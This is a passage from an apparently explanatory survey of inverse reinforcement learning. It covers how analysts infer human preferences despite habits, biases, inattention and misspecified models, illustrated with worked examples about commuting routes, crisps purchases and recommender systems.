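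A value-free habit is weaker evidence of a person's preferences than a model-free habit, because it reflects only what she used to do, not what used to pay off. She may have started the habit for a reason that no longer applies, such as roadworks on another road.

Some recent modeling supports including a habit term that grows with repetition. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026), people had 600 milliseconds to respond, and models with this term fitted better than models without it. At least half of the participants also seemed to adjust the habit's influence according to whether it helped or hindered them, so a fixed weight on habit may be too simple.

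Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, adapt the idea to simulated characters. Each possible action gets a score

$$U(a) = w_G\,Q(a) + w_H\,H(a)$$

where the two weights add up to 1, and stress, fatigue or mental load moves weight from goals to habits. Experiments with human judges supported the claim that the characters behave believably. Believable behavior doesn't establish how much weight a real person gives to habit, however.

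### Nine days in ten

Suppose a woman takes the same route to work on 9 days out of 10. The Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$ gives that route a utility $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$ higher than the alternative. Adding a *repetition term* to the model lets her past choices affect today's choice directly, which changes the inferred utility.

Daw and colleagues included a term of this kind that depends only on the previous choice. With their median estimates, someone choosing between two equally good options repeats the last one about 64 percent of the time. For the driver, the equivalent model is

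$$\ln\frac{P(\text{usual})}{P(\text{other})} = u + b \ \text{ after a usual day}, \qquad u - b \ \text{ after a day on the other route}$$

where $u$ is the utility of the usual route and $b$ is the pull of repetition. The order of the days now matters. If she returns to the usual route 90 percent of the time after a day on the other one, then $b = 0$ and $u$ is still 2.20. If she returns only half the time, she must repeat the usual route about 94.4 percent of the time to reach the same total, and the estimates are

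$$u = b = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 17 \approx 1.42$$

Repetition now accounts for more than a third of the apparent preference. But she might also take the other route for a week to drop off a visiting relative, and the model would wrongly count those trips as habit.

A habit that builds up over years is harder to detect, because it barely changes from one day to the next. In the value-free model, the strengths of the two habits settle near 0.9 and 0.1, the shares of days on each route. If $\theta$ is the weight on habit, the record implies only that

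$$u + \theta\,(0.9 - 0.1) = 2.20$$

Every row of this table fits the same record. The last column shows how often she would end up taking her usual route if she had started with a firm habit of taking the other one.

| Weight on habit, $\theta$ | Utility of the usual route, $u$ | Share of days on it after the opposite start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 90% |
| 1 | 1.40 | 90% |
| 2.75 | 0 | 10% |
| 4 | −1.00 | 1% |

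In the last row, she prefers the other route but takes the one she likes less nine days in ten. A longer record would not separate habit from preference as long as the habit stays constant, because a constant habit and a constant preference enter the formula in the same way. This is a practical case of the theorem that, for any reward and any behavior, there is some planner that would produce that behavior from that reward.

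### Changes that separate habit from preference

The analyst has to change something to tell the driver who has a real preference ($\theta = 0$) from the one who has only a habit ($\theta = 2.75$). We assume both drivers know about each change.

- *A delay that costs 2 points.* Both drivers immediately drop to about 55 percent. The first stays there. The second loses her habit as she uses the route less, and ends up taking it about one day in a hundred.
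- *A new office that makes the old route worse by 3 points overall.* The first driver takes it on about 5 percent of days, and the second at first on 31 percent.
- *A closure long enough for the habit to reverse.* When the road reopens, the first driver returns to it 90 percent of the time, and the second only 10 percent.

The delay is uninformative at first because it subtracts the same amount from the old route's unknown value. The new office works better because it gives that route a known value, whatever it was worth before. For the same reason, devaluation experiments need to make the outcome worthless to each participant, rather than just less attractive on average.

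If habit also reduces the weight on goals, as in Bao and colleagues' formula, a delay would have less effect from the start. But a delay would also have less effect on someone who doesn't mind sitting in traffic, so the analyst would need to measure separately how much it bothers her. The closure has a similar weakness, since a driver who stays with the new route may have discovered that she likes it.

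Another check is to change the situation but keep the outcome the same, as in the popcorn experiment. Suppose she leaves for the same office from a friend's house nearby, and the usual road is just as convenient from there. If she no longer takes it, that makes it more likely that her usual choice is a habit. But even clear evidence of habit would not mean her routine is a mistake. If the two routes are equally good, the habit saves her a decision every morning without making the trip any worse.

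## Learning the bias instead of assuming it

In every model so far, the analyst decides in advance which influence to look for, and a wrong choice can cause harm. Shah and colleagues return to the graduate student who misses a deadline after some sleepless nights. An analyst who attributes the missed deadline to a pull toward immediate rewards, rather than to a bad estimate of the work, might infer that the student enjoys writing all night. An assistant acting on that inference could delete the unfinished paper so that the student can write it again.

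Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so many researchers have suggested estimating the planner from data along with the reward.

### Assumptions that make a planner learnable

Because some planner reconciles any reward with any behavior, data alone cannot do this. Shah and colleagues consider three assumptions that could help:

- *Same planner*: the person plans in the same way in similar tasks.
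- *Known rewards*: in some of the tasks, the analyst already knows what the person wants.
- *Near-optimal behavior*: the person is fairly good at getting what she wants.

The first assumption is not enough by itself, because an analyst could still reverse both the planner and the reward in every task. Either of the other two assumptions rules this out. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the first is also a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different tasks. For example, someone who plans journeys carefully may still shop on impulse.

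### A test on simulated demonstrators

Shah and colleagues used a neural network as the planner. It takes a map and a reward for each square, and outputs a probability for each move. Training can adjust either the network or the rewards, keeping the other fixed, until the network's moves match the demonstrator's.

The maps were random 14×14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty, and moves sometimes slipped sideways. There were twelve simulated demonstrators, made up of six types and a noisy version of each that followed the Boltzmann formula. One type planned perfectly, and two were hyperbolic discounters, one naive and one sophisticated. A myopic type looked only a few steps ahead, an overconfident one underestimated the risk of slipping, and an underconfident one overestimated it.

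Every method received 8,000 demonstrations. The version with known rewards trained the planner on 7,000 demonstrations paired with their rewards, then used it to help infer the rewards for the other 1,000. The version without known rewards first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the biased demonstrations.

Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning perfectly for the reward it inferred and measuring how much true reward the plan earned, as a percentage of the maximum. They also tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's moves after the walls changed. The last column gives the range over the twelve demonstrators.

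| Planner | Reward, average of all twelve | Reward, optimal demonstrator | Reward, Boltzmann demonstrator | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimality | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% | 54–62% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann noise | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% | 54–63% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% | 55–63% |
| Network, learned from a near-optimal start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% | 56–64% |
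| Network, learned without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 62–73% |
| Exact planner, assumes optimality | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% | 20–26% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. The advantage was largest for the noisy hyperbolic discounters, where learning from known rewards earned about 99 percent and assuming Boltzmann noise about 76 percent. Assuming optimality did well for demonstrators without noise, even biased ones. Shah and colleagues suggest that these demonstrators usually reached the best square in the end, and knowing which square was best was almost enough to score well.

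The exact planner in the last row calculates the best moves directly instead of approximating them with a network, which separates approximation error from the error of assuming optimality. For an optimal demonstrator, it earned 98.1 percent, against 87.3 percent for the network that made the same assumption, so approximation lowered the score by about 11 points. For the Boltzmann demonstrator, both earned less than 9 percent, so the error came from assuming optimality. A perfect planner varies its choice between two actions only if they are equally good. If a noisy person takes the better action 60 percent of the time, an analyst who assumes perfect planning must either conclude that neither action is better or accept a poor fit. Noise did less damage with the noisy underconfident demonstrator, for which the exact planner still earned 92.1 percent.

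Shah and colleagues concluded that the harm from approximation was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias, and recommended an approach between learning everything and relying on known human biases. Their comparison did not include an exact planner that allows for noise, which most analysts would use.

### The best predictions came with the worst rewards

Without the near-optimal start, the learned planner predicted the moves of all twelve demonstrators better than any other method but recovered almost none of the reward. Its training did not tie the numbers the network took as "rewards" to what the demonstrator wanted. The network could reproduce the behavior even if low numbers marked desirable outcomes or the numbers simply encoded routes.

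The exact planner, by contrast, recovered nearly all of the optimal demonstrator's reward but predicted only about 26 percent of the demonstrator's moves. Guessing among the five possible moves would get 20 percent right. Several moves are often equally good, as Shah and colleagues point out, so a planner can find the right destination by a different route. The networks may have learned which of the equally good moves the demonstrators tended to make.

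This matters because with real people there is no true reward to check against. Analysts usually choose between models by how well they predict new behavior, and here that test would have led them to choose the worst model. Testing in changed surroundings would not have helped, because the walls had already been moved for this test. The study of foresight in road crossing and driving produced a milder version of the same result, in which a program that copied people without inferring any reward predicted best.

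Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, makes a similar point about Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on more than ten million choices from 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicted choices better than the specialized models for each task, but Pirolli argues that predicting behavior does not explain it. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) suggests a more modest use for such models: estimating how much of people's behavior in a task is predictable. If an analyst's model of rewards and biases predicts much less than that, it is missing something, but a model that predicts as much could still have the wrong rewards.

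Researchers cannot always give up on inferring rewards and settle for predicting behavior. Rawat and Rust describe Denmark's very high tax on new cars, which had varied so little that economists could not tell directly from past purchases what a cut would do. Instead, they inferred buyers' preferences and simulated the change. They found that a lower tax on cars with a higher tax on fuel could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. Claims about who is better off depend on having the right preferences, which accurate predictions do not guarantee.

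### From behavior directly to reward

With enough known rewards, an analyst can infer new ones without first learning how the demonstrator plans. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on pairs of behavior and reward to predict the reward from the behavior. In the gridworlds of Shah and colleagues, this method earned close to the maximum reward for every kind of demonstrator and always did at least as well as learning the planner from known rewards. The poor results of 2019 therefore came partly from the technique used.

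The method can even learn from behavior that is consistently wrong. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace from its goal. The network's training data included the true goals for other tasks, so it learned to reverse the error. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 93 percent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 96 percent for one trained on the true rewards. Robots trained with standard imitation methods ended up farther from the goal than they started.

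Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a suitable network, the method infers rewards as accurately as the behavior allows, as long as people behave the same way during training and when the method is used. When two rewards lead to the same behavior, the network outputs their average, weighted by how common each was in the training data. Suppose two in three daily smokers in the data want to quit, with a reward of −1 for smoking, and the rest are content, with a reward of +1. The network will then assign every daily smoker a reward of −0.33, even though no smoker in the data has that reward.

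Someone must also supply the known rewards. In a simulation the programmer sets them, and in a laboratory game the experimenter can pay people for points. But a person's biases in a game may differ from her biases about smoking, and to label real smokers' rewards, researchers must decide what the smokers want by some other means. That problem has not arisen for this method or the one from 2019, because both studies used only simulated behavior.

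### What the person overlooks

Another approach is to learn one kind of bias while fixing the rest of the planner. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who first chooses which objects to notice, and then plans perfectly as if nothing else were there. The driver notices a set of objects $C$ with probability

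$$P(C) \propto \exp\Big(V(C) - |C| + \sum_i \lambda_i\, n_i(C)\Big)$$

$V(C)$ is how well the resulting plan works in the real world, $|C|$ is the number of objects noticed, which represents mental effort, and $n_i(C)$ is how many of them are of type $i$. The weight $\lambda_i$ is the bias. For instance, a negative weight for ice describes someone who tends to ignore ice because they learned to drive in southern California.

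Suppose noticing one ice patch improves the plan by 5 points, and noticing another, next to parked cars, improves it by 30. Without a bias, the log odds that the driver notices the first patch are $5 - 1 = 4$, so she notices it about 98 percent of the time. With $\lambda = -10$, the log odds fall to $-6$, and she almost always overlooks that patch. For the second patch, the log odds with the same bias are $30 - 1 - 10 = 19$, so she still avoids it.

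Banerjee and colleagues estimate the weights and assume that the reward is known. They estimated biases only for simulated drivers. For 1,000 drivers in a simple grid, they recovered the weights for ice and traffic cones well, but those for parked cars less accurately. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers tend to notice parked cars whatever their bias, and a bias that rarely affects behavior is hard to estimate. The results were similarly good for another 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, using the equivalent of 12 minutes of driving from each.

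They also tested whether ordinary IRL could explain a driver who overlooks ice as one who likes it. They kept the true reward, added bonuses for driving on ice, and fitted the bonuses, the amount of noise and the discount factor. The simulated driver had crossed two ice patches between cones about equally often. The best-fitting IRL driver crossed the first, largely avoided the second, and sometimes failed to reach its destination. No bonus of this kind could reproduce the driver's behavior. A reward that scored every move in every square separately could have come closer, but it would have recorded the driving without plausibly explaining what the driver wanted.

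Whether people choose what to notice in this way is less certain. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) reports experiments in which people planned a route and could see hidden obstacles only by moving a mouse over them. In two experiments, the attention model that Banerjee and colleagues build on correlated at 0.65 and 0.74 with how often people looked at each obstacle, compared with 0.88 and 0.95 for a rival model.

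An analyst can also direct a person's attention instead of inferring it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot asks for new demonstrations that focus on features the person seems to have neglected. The inference then uses a high $\beta$ for the features the person was told to watch and a low value for the others. The developers tuned both values on simulated feedback, so it is uncertain how closely they match people's attention.

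### What the record leaves out

The opposite problem arises when the person saw something the analyst did not. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who choose treatment A for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for the rest. If the record omits blood pressure, an analyst using standard IRL will conclude that B is better and that doctors make a mistake with one patient in four.

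Economists' models allow for hidden reasons, but in the standard model Rawat and Rust describe, these reasons change at random from one step to the next. That does not fit a patient whose blood pressure stays low all week. Benac and colleagues give each patient one hidden factor that lasts the whole stay. They first fit an ordinary reward to all patients, then hold it fixed and look for the smallest patient-specific changes to it that would make the doctors' actions look nearly optimal. They estimate the size of these changes but do not try to recover the missing facts.

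In simulated navigation tasks, the estimated size of the changes was 1.2 when the record omitted one yes-or-no fact and 2.7 when it omitted two. Benac and colleagues then used real records of intensive-care clinicians treating low blood pressure. With all the recorded measurements, the share of treatment decisions that the model matched rose from 63.2 to 89.4 percent, and the estimated size of the changes was 5.6. With only the time of each decision, the share rose from 54.8 to 90.2 percent, and the estimated size was 13.7.

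The better match is weak evidence, because the method fits each patient's changes to the same decisions those changes are then used to explain. The size of the changes is more informative, since smaller changes were needed when the record contained more information. But the method assumes that the clinicians were nearly optimal, so a doctor who favored one drug out of habit throughout a patient's stay would look like one who knew something missing from the record.

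The same happens with the crisps if the analyst has no record of the display. This method could detect that something is missing, but it would also imply that the person was right to buy on the evenings they did, which is false if the display was a temptation.

### People who are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with experience. A viewer may try several genres before discovering that she prefers thrillers, and a recommender system that treats her early choices as settled tastes will infer the wrong preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer from the actions alone of someone who is still learning what she likes. The results are mathematical, with no experiments on people or simulated agents.

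They first assume only that the person's average shortfall from the best action shrinks toward zero. The observer can then learn which action is best by predicting that it is whatever the person did last. The observer isn't guaranteed to learn anything more, because someone who always picks the best action doesn't reveal how she ranks the others.

A stronger assumption is that the person's choices follow the Boltzmann formula and her estimates of the rewards approach the truth. The observer can then recover the full reward from how often she chooses each option. Suppose she watches ten films in each of three genres, then settles into choosing thrillers 60 percent of the time, comedies 30 percent and documentaries 10 percent. With $\beta = 1$, the true reward of thrillers exceeds that of documentaries by $\ln(0.6/0.1) = \ln 6 \approx 1.79$.

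| Films after the first 30 | Thrillers : documentaries | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28 : 13 | 0.77 |
| 300 | 190 : 40 | 1.56 |
| 3,000 | 1,810 : 310 | 1.76 |

More data helps here because the early errors make up a smaller share of the record as it grows. Cravings and habits need not fade like this. Both assumptions imply that a person's settled behavior favors what is best for her, which is false of a daily smoker who wants to quit. Repetition strengthens a habit, so experience can even make the evidence worse.

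## Testing how far a wrong model misleads

Whether analysts write down a planner or learn one from data, they will get it at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate point out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behavior would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. An analyst can use a rough model now and improve it later if small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. But if a small error can reverse the inferred reward, a nearly correct model may be no safer than a bad one.

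### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one theorem in support of each possibility. In both, the reward depends on one or more unknown numbers $\theta$, like the utility $u$ of buying crisps, and the analyst estimates them by maximum likelihood. The error in the reward is the squared distance between the estimate $\tilde\theta$ and the true value $\theta^*$. The error in the model is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

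$$D = \sum_a \pi^*(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\tilde\pi(a)}$$

Here $\pi^*(a)$ is the probability that the person takes action $a$, and $\tilde\pi(a)$ is the probability that the model gives for someone with the same reward. $D$ is zero if the two are always equal, and grows as the person more often takes actions to which the model gives low probability.

The discouraging theorem applies to actions on a continuous scale, such as turning a dial anywhere from 0 to 1. Suppose a person wants the dial near 0 but has an odd attraction to settings extremely close to 1. The range of those settings is so narrow that $D$ is tiny, yet it contains the person's single most likely setting. An analyst who sees one setting, exactly 1, infers that the person wants the dial near 1. Hong and colleagues prove that for any model and any data, there is such a person for whom the squared error in the inferred preference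 is more than half the largest possible. They consider the case unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to occur exactly where the data fall.

The encouraging theorem requires *strong log-concavity*. Take any action and plot the logarithm of its probability against $\theta$. The curve must bend downward everywhere, at a rate of at least some positive number $c$, so it can't fall and then rise again. Hong and colleagues assume this of both the true and the assumed behavior, and prove that the average error over possible datasets is then limited:

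$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

This follows from a short argument, at least with plenty of data. The estimate is the reward at which the model fits the behavior best. The true reward falls short of a perfect fit by $D$, so it fits worse than the estimate by at most $D$. But log-concavity implies that a reward at distance $d$ from the estimate fits worse by at least $\tfrac{c}{2}d^2$. So for the true reward, $d^2$ can't exceed $2D/c$.

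In the crisps example, suppose the true utility of buying is −0.4 and the display adds 0.4 to the pull of the crisps without changing what the person wants. The person then buys half the time, and an analyst who ignores the display infers a utility of 0. At the true utility, the analyst's model predicts purchases on 40 percent of evenings, which gives $D \approx 0.020$. If utilities lie between −2 and 2, $c$ is about 0.076, and the theorem limits the squared error to about 0.52. The estimate can be off by at most 0.72, and it is actually off by 0.4.

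Now suppose that the true utility is −1.39 and the display adds 2.23, as in one of the earlier readings of the twenty evenings. $D$ is then 0.58, and the estimate is off by 2.23. The theorem still holds, but it isn't reassuring here. The analyst can't tell which case applies, because calculating $D$ requires the true reward, which the analyst is trying to find. At the inferred utility of +0.85, the wrong model perfectly predicts purchases when the display is in view.

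Log-concavity can also fail in simple settings. Hong and colleagues describe a 3×3 grid in which going up from the center is best if $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who goes up could therefore have a low or a high $\theta$, and a small change in the model could move the estimate from one to the other. The proof also assumes that the reward is identifiable. Hong and colleagues call this assumption rather strong, but they make it to study misspecification separately.

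For particular biases, they show that $D$ is at most proportional to the size of the bias, but the limit can be too loose to use. With five actions, rewards of at most 3, and discount factors of 0.98 for the analyst and 0.97 for the person, their formula allows $D$ to be as large as 500.

Their experiments were more reassuring. In small gridworlds and a game about landing a spacecraft, errors in the inferred reward were small when $D$ was small, whether the simulated people were shortsighted or misjudged the physics. The researchers also recorded ten people playing the landing game, who often crashed because they didn't allow for gravity. They trained a program to imitate these players, and the inferred reward improved steadily as they mixed more of the program's behavior into the assumed model. But they only had to infer the landing pad's location, and an analyst of real cravings has no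 correct model to mix in.

### When a slight error reverses the answer

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) judge an inferred reward by whether it ranks policies as the true reward does, and they classify the errors that each standard model tolerates. A model of perfect optimality tolerates none. If the person is equally reliable in every situation, the Boltzmann model tolerates a wrong $\beta$, sometimes called the temperature parameter, because the mistake only rescales the inferred utilities.

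An analyst who needs only the best policy, not the whole ranking, needs much weaker conditions. The Boltzmann model identifies that policy for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A daily smoker who wants to quit does not meet this condition, and neither does someone who usually buys crisps against her preferences when she sees them.

No standard model is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong *transition function*, the description of where each action leads. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a nearly correct discount factor need not give a similar ranking of policies, although Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2023 that it would. The paper compares two rewards using a distance that ignores potential shaping and other changes that don't affect the ranking. The distance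 is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. However small the error in the discount factor, the analyst cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5.

For example, suppose the person at the corner, who can go home or enter a shop and buy crisps, has a discount factor of 0.51 per step, and the analyst assumes 0.5. Both inferred rewards in the table fit her behavior perfectly under the analyst's assumption. The last column gives the advantage of entering the shop over going home, calculated with her real discount factor.

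| Reward | Enter | Go home | Buy | Leave empty-handed | Advantage of entering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 1.06 |
| Inferred, version A | 0.06 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 1.12 |
| Inferred, version B | 500.06 | 2 | −994 | −1,000 | −8.88 |

An analyst who arrives at version A makes a negligible mistake, but one who arrives at version B will advise her to go home. The data fit both versions equally well, so the danger comes from a slight error combined with an ambiguous reward.

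Errors about where actions lead can do the same. In an example adapted from Skalse and Abate, a person walks on ice, where each step is equally likely to go straight, slip diagonally to one side, or slip diagonally to the other. Under the first reward, any step that takes her further right earns 1. Under the second, a straight step right earns −1 and a diagonal one earns 2. A step to the right earns 1 on average in both cases. If steps to the left earn the same amounts with the signs reversed, she behaves identically on ice under either reward. On dry ground, the first reward would lead her right and the second left. An analyst who doesn't know about the ice could infer the wrong reward.

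### Why the theorems don't conflict

The two groups of researchers would often disagree about whether an error is large. Someone with a utility of +0.01 for crisps buys them on 50.25 percent of evenings, and someone with a utility of −0.01 buys them on 49.75 percent. The squared distance between the utilities is only 0.0004, but by Skalse and Abate's measure the two rewards are as far apart as possible, because one person prefers crisps and the other prefers to go without. An analyst who infers a utility of 6 when the true value is 3 has a squared error of 9 but still gets the ranking right.

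Hong and colleagues also assume away the ambiguity that makes version B possible, and they average over the datasets a person might produce. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every reward the person might have, so a single bad case breaks it. They criticize Hong and colleagues for barely examining whether log-concavity usually holds. But their theorems don't show that bad cases are common, and they acknowledge that an analyst with good prior information might rarely encounter one.

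Restricting the possible rewards can rule out bad cases. For instance, fixing the reward for leaving the shop empty-handed at 0 excludes version B, but that value is an untested assumption. Demonstrations in varied surroundings are a better remedy when they can be arranged. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let a program choose which of 100 random mazes to use for each new demonstration. With 20 demonstrations, it learned a reward that worked as well across the mazes as one learned from 100 demonstrations that took the mazes in turn. It often chose mazes with no reachable goal, because aimless wandering there shows that all the ordinary squares are worth the same. The demonstrators were simulated and behaved as the program assumed, so the method reduces ambiguity but doesn't correct for a bias.

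### Comparing biases in simulation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested how much harm familiar biases usually do, which the theorems don't show. They changed parts of the Bellman equation, which defines $Q(s,a)$, the total value of an action to someone who plans perfectly. The equation adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over where the first action may lead.

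| Part of the equation | Change | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the maximum | Favor better actions without always taking the best | Boltzmann noise |
| Probabilities | Make likely results seem more certain | Illusion of control |
| Probabilities | Inflate the chance of good or of bad results | Optimism or pessimism |
| Reward | Compress large amounts and give losses a different weight | Prospect bias |
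| Adding present and future | Count the best moment instead of the total | Neglect of duration |
| Discounting | Lower $\gamma$, look only a few steps ahead, or discount hyperbolically | Shortsightedness |

Chan and colleagues generated 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions, and 64 candidate rewards. A simulated person acted on one of the candidates, and an analyst computed the exact Bayesian probability of each candidate. They scored the analyst by the probability assigned to the true reward.

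When the analyst knew the bias exactly, every type of bias except prospect bias could make inference better than perfect rationality did, given the right strength and enough data. Strong optimists were the most informative. A biased person can reveal more because her behavior may vary more with what she wants. In a driving simulation with four candidate rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whatever their reward, so their behavior revealed almost nothing about it. Drivers who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged if they didn't.

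The benefit disappeared when the analyst treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational. The wrong model did far more harm than any difference between the biases, and in some cases the analyst would have done better to ignore the data. An analyst who ignores the data and gives all 64 candidates equal probability gives the true one about 1.6 percent, while one who becomes confident in a wrong candidate may give the true one much less. For example, a shortsighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she never considers the larger one further off, and the analyst concludes that she doesn't much want the larger one.

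A roughly correct model was often enough to avoid this. Analysts who assumed the right type of bias at the wrong strength often did much better than those who assumed Boltzmann noise. Analysts who thought a person looked only a few steps ahead, when she actually discounted steeply, often did much better too. These results favor modeling a suspected bias even when its size is uncertain. But each simulated person had a single bias of a known form, and the researchers picked the most informative strength of each bias after seeing the results.

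An analyst can also be wrong about which options a person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she doesn't notice the cheaper ones. An analyst who thinks she compared both will infer that she likes flashy packaging and high prices. In their simulations, such errors usually didn't change the best policy, but sometimes they did great harm. In the worst case, the analyst thinks the person rejected options that were never available, and infers the opposite of what the person wants. Errors are easiest to catch when the person does something the model treats as impossible.

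### A sensitivity analysis

Since a good fit can't show that a model is right, an analyst can instead test how much each conclusion depends on the model:

1. List the models that remain plausible in light of outside evidence, and infer the reward under each.
2. Within each model, change one parameter at a time over a range chosen beforehand, and note where a conclusion reverses.
3. Simulate people with known rewards under one model and infer their rewards under another, to find out which mistakes are costly.
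4. Report which conclusions hold throughout, and which assumption each of the others needs.

For the crisps, the first step gives three models that fit the twenty evenings equally well. In the third model, the cloth makes the person overlook the crisps on 71 percent of the evenings when it covers them.

| Model | Utility of buying, display visible | Utility of buying, display covered | Purchases if the shop always covers the display |
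|---|---|---|---|
| The display changes what the person wants | +0.85 | −1.39 | 20% |
| The display triggers impulses | −1.39 | −1.39 | 20% |
| The cloth makes the person forget | +0.85 | +0.85 | 20% |

All three models predict that a permanent cover would reduce purchases to 20 percent of evenings. They differ on whether the person prefers crisps in either situation.

The second step shows that the probability of an impulse matters more than $\beta$ in the impulse model. Changing $\beta$ from 0.5 to 2 moves the utility from −2.77 to −0.69, so the person still prefers to go without. But if the display may also affect what the person wants, the conclusion for evenings with the display visible reverses at an impulse probability of 0.4.

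Changing one parameter at a time can miss reversals that require two changes. If the probability of an impulse is lowered from 0.625 to 0.45, the utility with the display visible is −0.18. If the probability stays at 0.625 but the person overlooks a visible display on one in ten evenings without an impulse, the utility is −1.25. Neither change alone reverses the preference, but together they raise the utility to +0.02. The analyst should therefore also test combined changes to parameters that push the estimate in the same direction.

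A report on the crisps could then state that covering the display reduces purchases from seven evenings in ten to two in ten. It could add that, if the display triggers an impulse more than about half the time, the person would rather not buy crisps when they are in view.

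## Using ratings, advance choices and commitments

An analyst cannot determine from the twenty evenings alone how often the display triggers an impulse. But the person might also rate the crisps after eating them, choose tomorrow's snack today, or ask the shopkeeper not to sell them crisps. Such evidence can rule out some explanations of the purchases. Because it is also behavior, the analyst needs assumptions about how people rate, plan and commit, as well as how they buy.

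### Ratings combined with choices

Anwar and colleagues infer what people want from the difference between what they choose and how they rate it afterward. In their model, each film or video has an *enrichment* $u$, which is the value the user really wants, and a *temptation* $v$, which is its immediate appeal. Users choose the option with the highest choice score $C$, and their ratings depend on a rating score $R$:

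$$C = \lambda_C\,u + (1-\lambda_C)\,v \qquad\quad R = \lambda_F\,u + (1-\lambda_F)\,v$$

The weights $\lambda_C$ and $\lambda_F$ lie between 0 and 1. Anwar and colleagues assume that $\lambda_F > \lambda_C$, meaning that enrichment counts for more in ratings than in choices, because people usually think harder when they rate something. If the analyst knows both weights and both scores, then

$$u = \frac{(1-\lambda_C)\,R - (1-\lambda_F)\,C}{\lambda_F-\lambda_C}$$

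Suppose the weights are 0.3 for choices and 0.8 for ratings, and a video has a choice score of 0.65 and a rating score of 0.40. Then the video has modest value ($u = 0.3$) and is very tempting ($v = 0.8$). But if the rating weight is 0.5, the same scores give $u \approx -0.23$ and $v \approx 1.03$, and the user would be better off without the video.

The method is also sensitive to errors when people rate options much as they choose between them, because the denominator is then small. An error of 0.05 in the rating score changes $u$ by 0.07 when the weights are 0.3 and 0.8, but by 0.35 when they are 0.3 and 0.4.

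The assumption that $\lambda_F > \lambda_C$ also determines which of the two influences counts as the preference. If we swap $u$ and $v$ and replace each weight with one minus itself, every click and rating stays the same. For example, weights of 0.7 for choices and 0.2 for ratings, with $u = 0.8$ and $v = 0.3$, produce the same scores as before. At best, the data can separate the two influences, and calling one of them enrichment requires a normative assumption. That assumption is often reasonable, but it fails for someone who loves silly comedies and gives them two stars to look serious.

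A real platform can't observe either score directly. Anwar and colleagues estimate both scores and the weights from star ratings and from which items users pick over others. Users can also do something else, such as sleep or study, which the platform can't see. They therefore assume that the choice scores of these outside options follow a normal distribution, and that the platform can learn the options' average enrichment from brief surveys.

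The outside options affect what the platform should recommend. Suppose their choice scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the platform can suggest either the video ($u=0.3$, $v=0.8$) or a documentary ($u=0.9$, $v=0.1$). With a weight of 0.3 on enrichment, the user accepts the video 77 percent of the time and the documentary 21 percent. If the outside options provide no enrichment, suggesting the video gives higher average enrichment, 0.23 against 0.19. If they provide 0.5, as studying might, suggesting the documentary is better, at 0.58 against 0.35, mostly because the user usually ignores it and studies. If the rating weight is really 0.5, suggesting the video to someone whose outside options provide no enrichment does harm, with an average enrichment of −0.17.

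Anwar and colleagues tested their recommender on MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 users. It beat recommenders based on ratings alone and on clicks alone. However, MovieLens doesn't record which films people passed over, so they simulated the clicks. They also assumed that temptation has no effect on these ratings ($\lambda_F = 1$), and that the fitted model was correct when they measured how well users did. The test shows that the recommender works if the model is right, but doesn't establish whether real ratings reveal what people want.

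The delay before a rating may also matter, because people who rate an AI system's answer as they read it have had little time for the reflection that the method relies on.

### Whether people come back

A platform can also look at whether users return. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective side alone decides whether to open an app. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) assume that people may also return on impulse, and try to separate the two motives by timing. They assume that a tempting session makes people want to return but that this effect fades quickly, while the effect of a useful session lasts longer.

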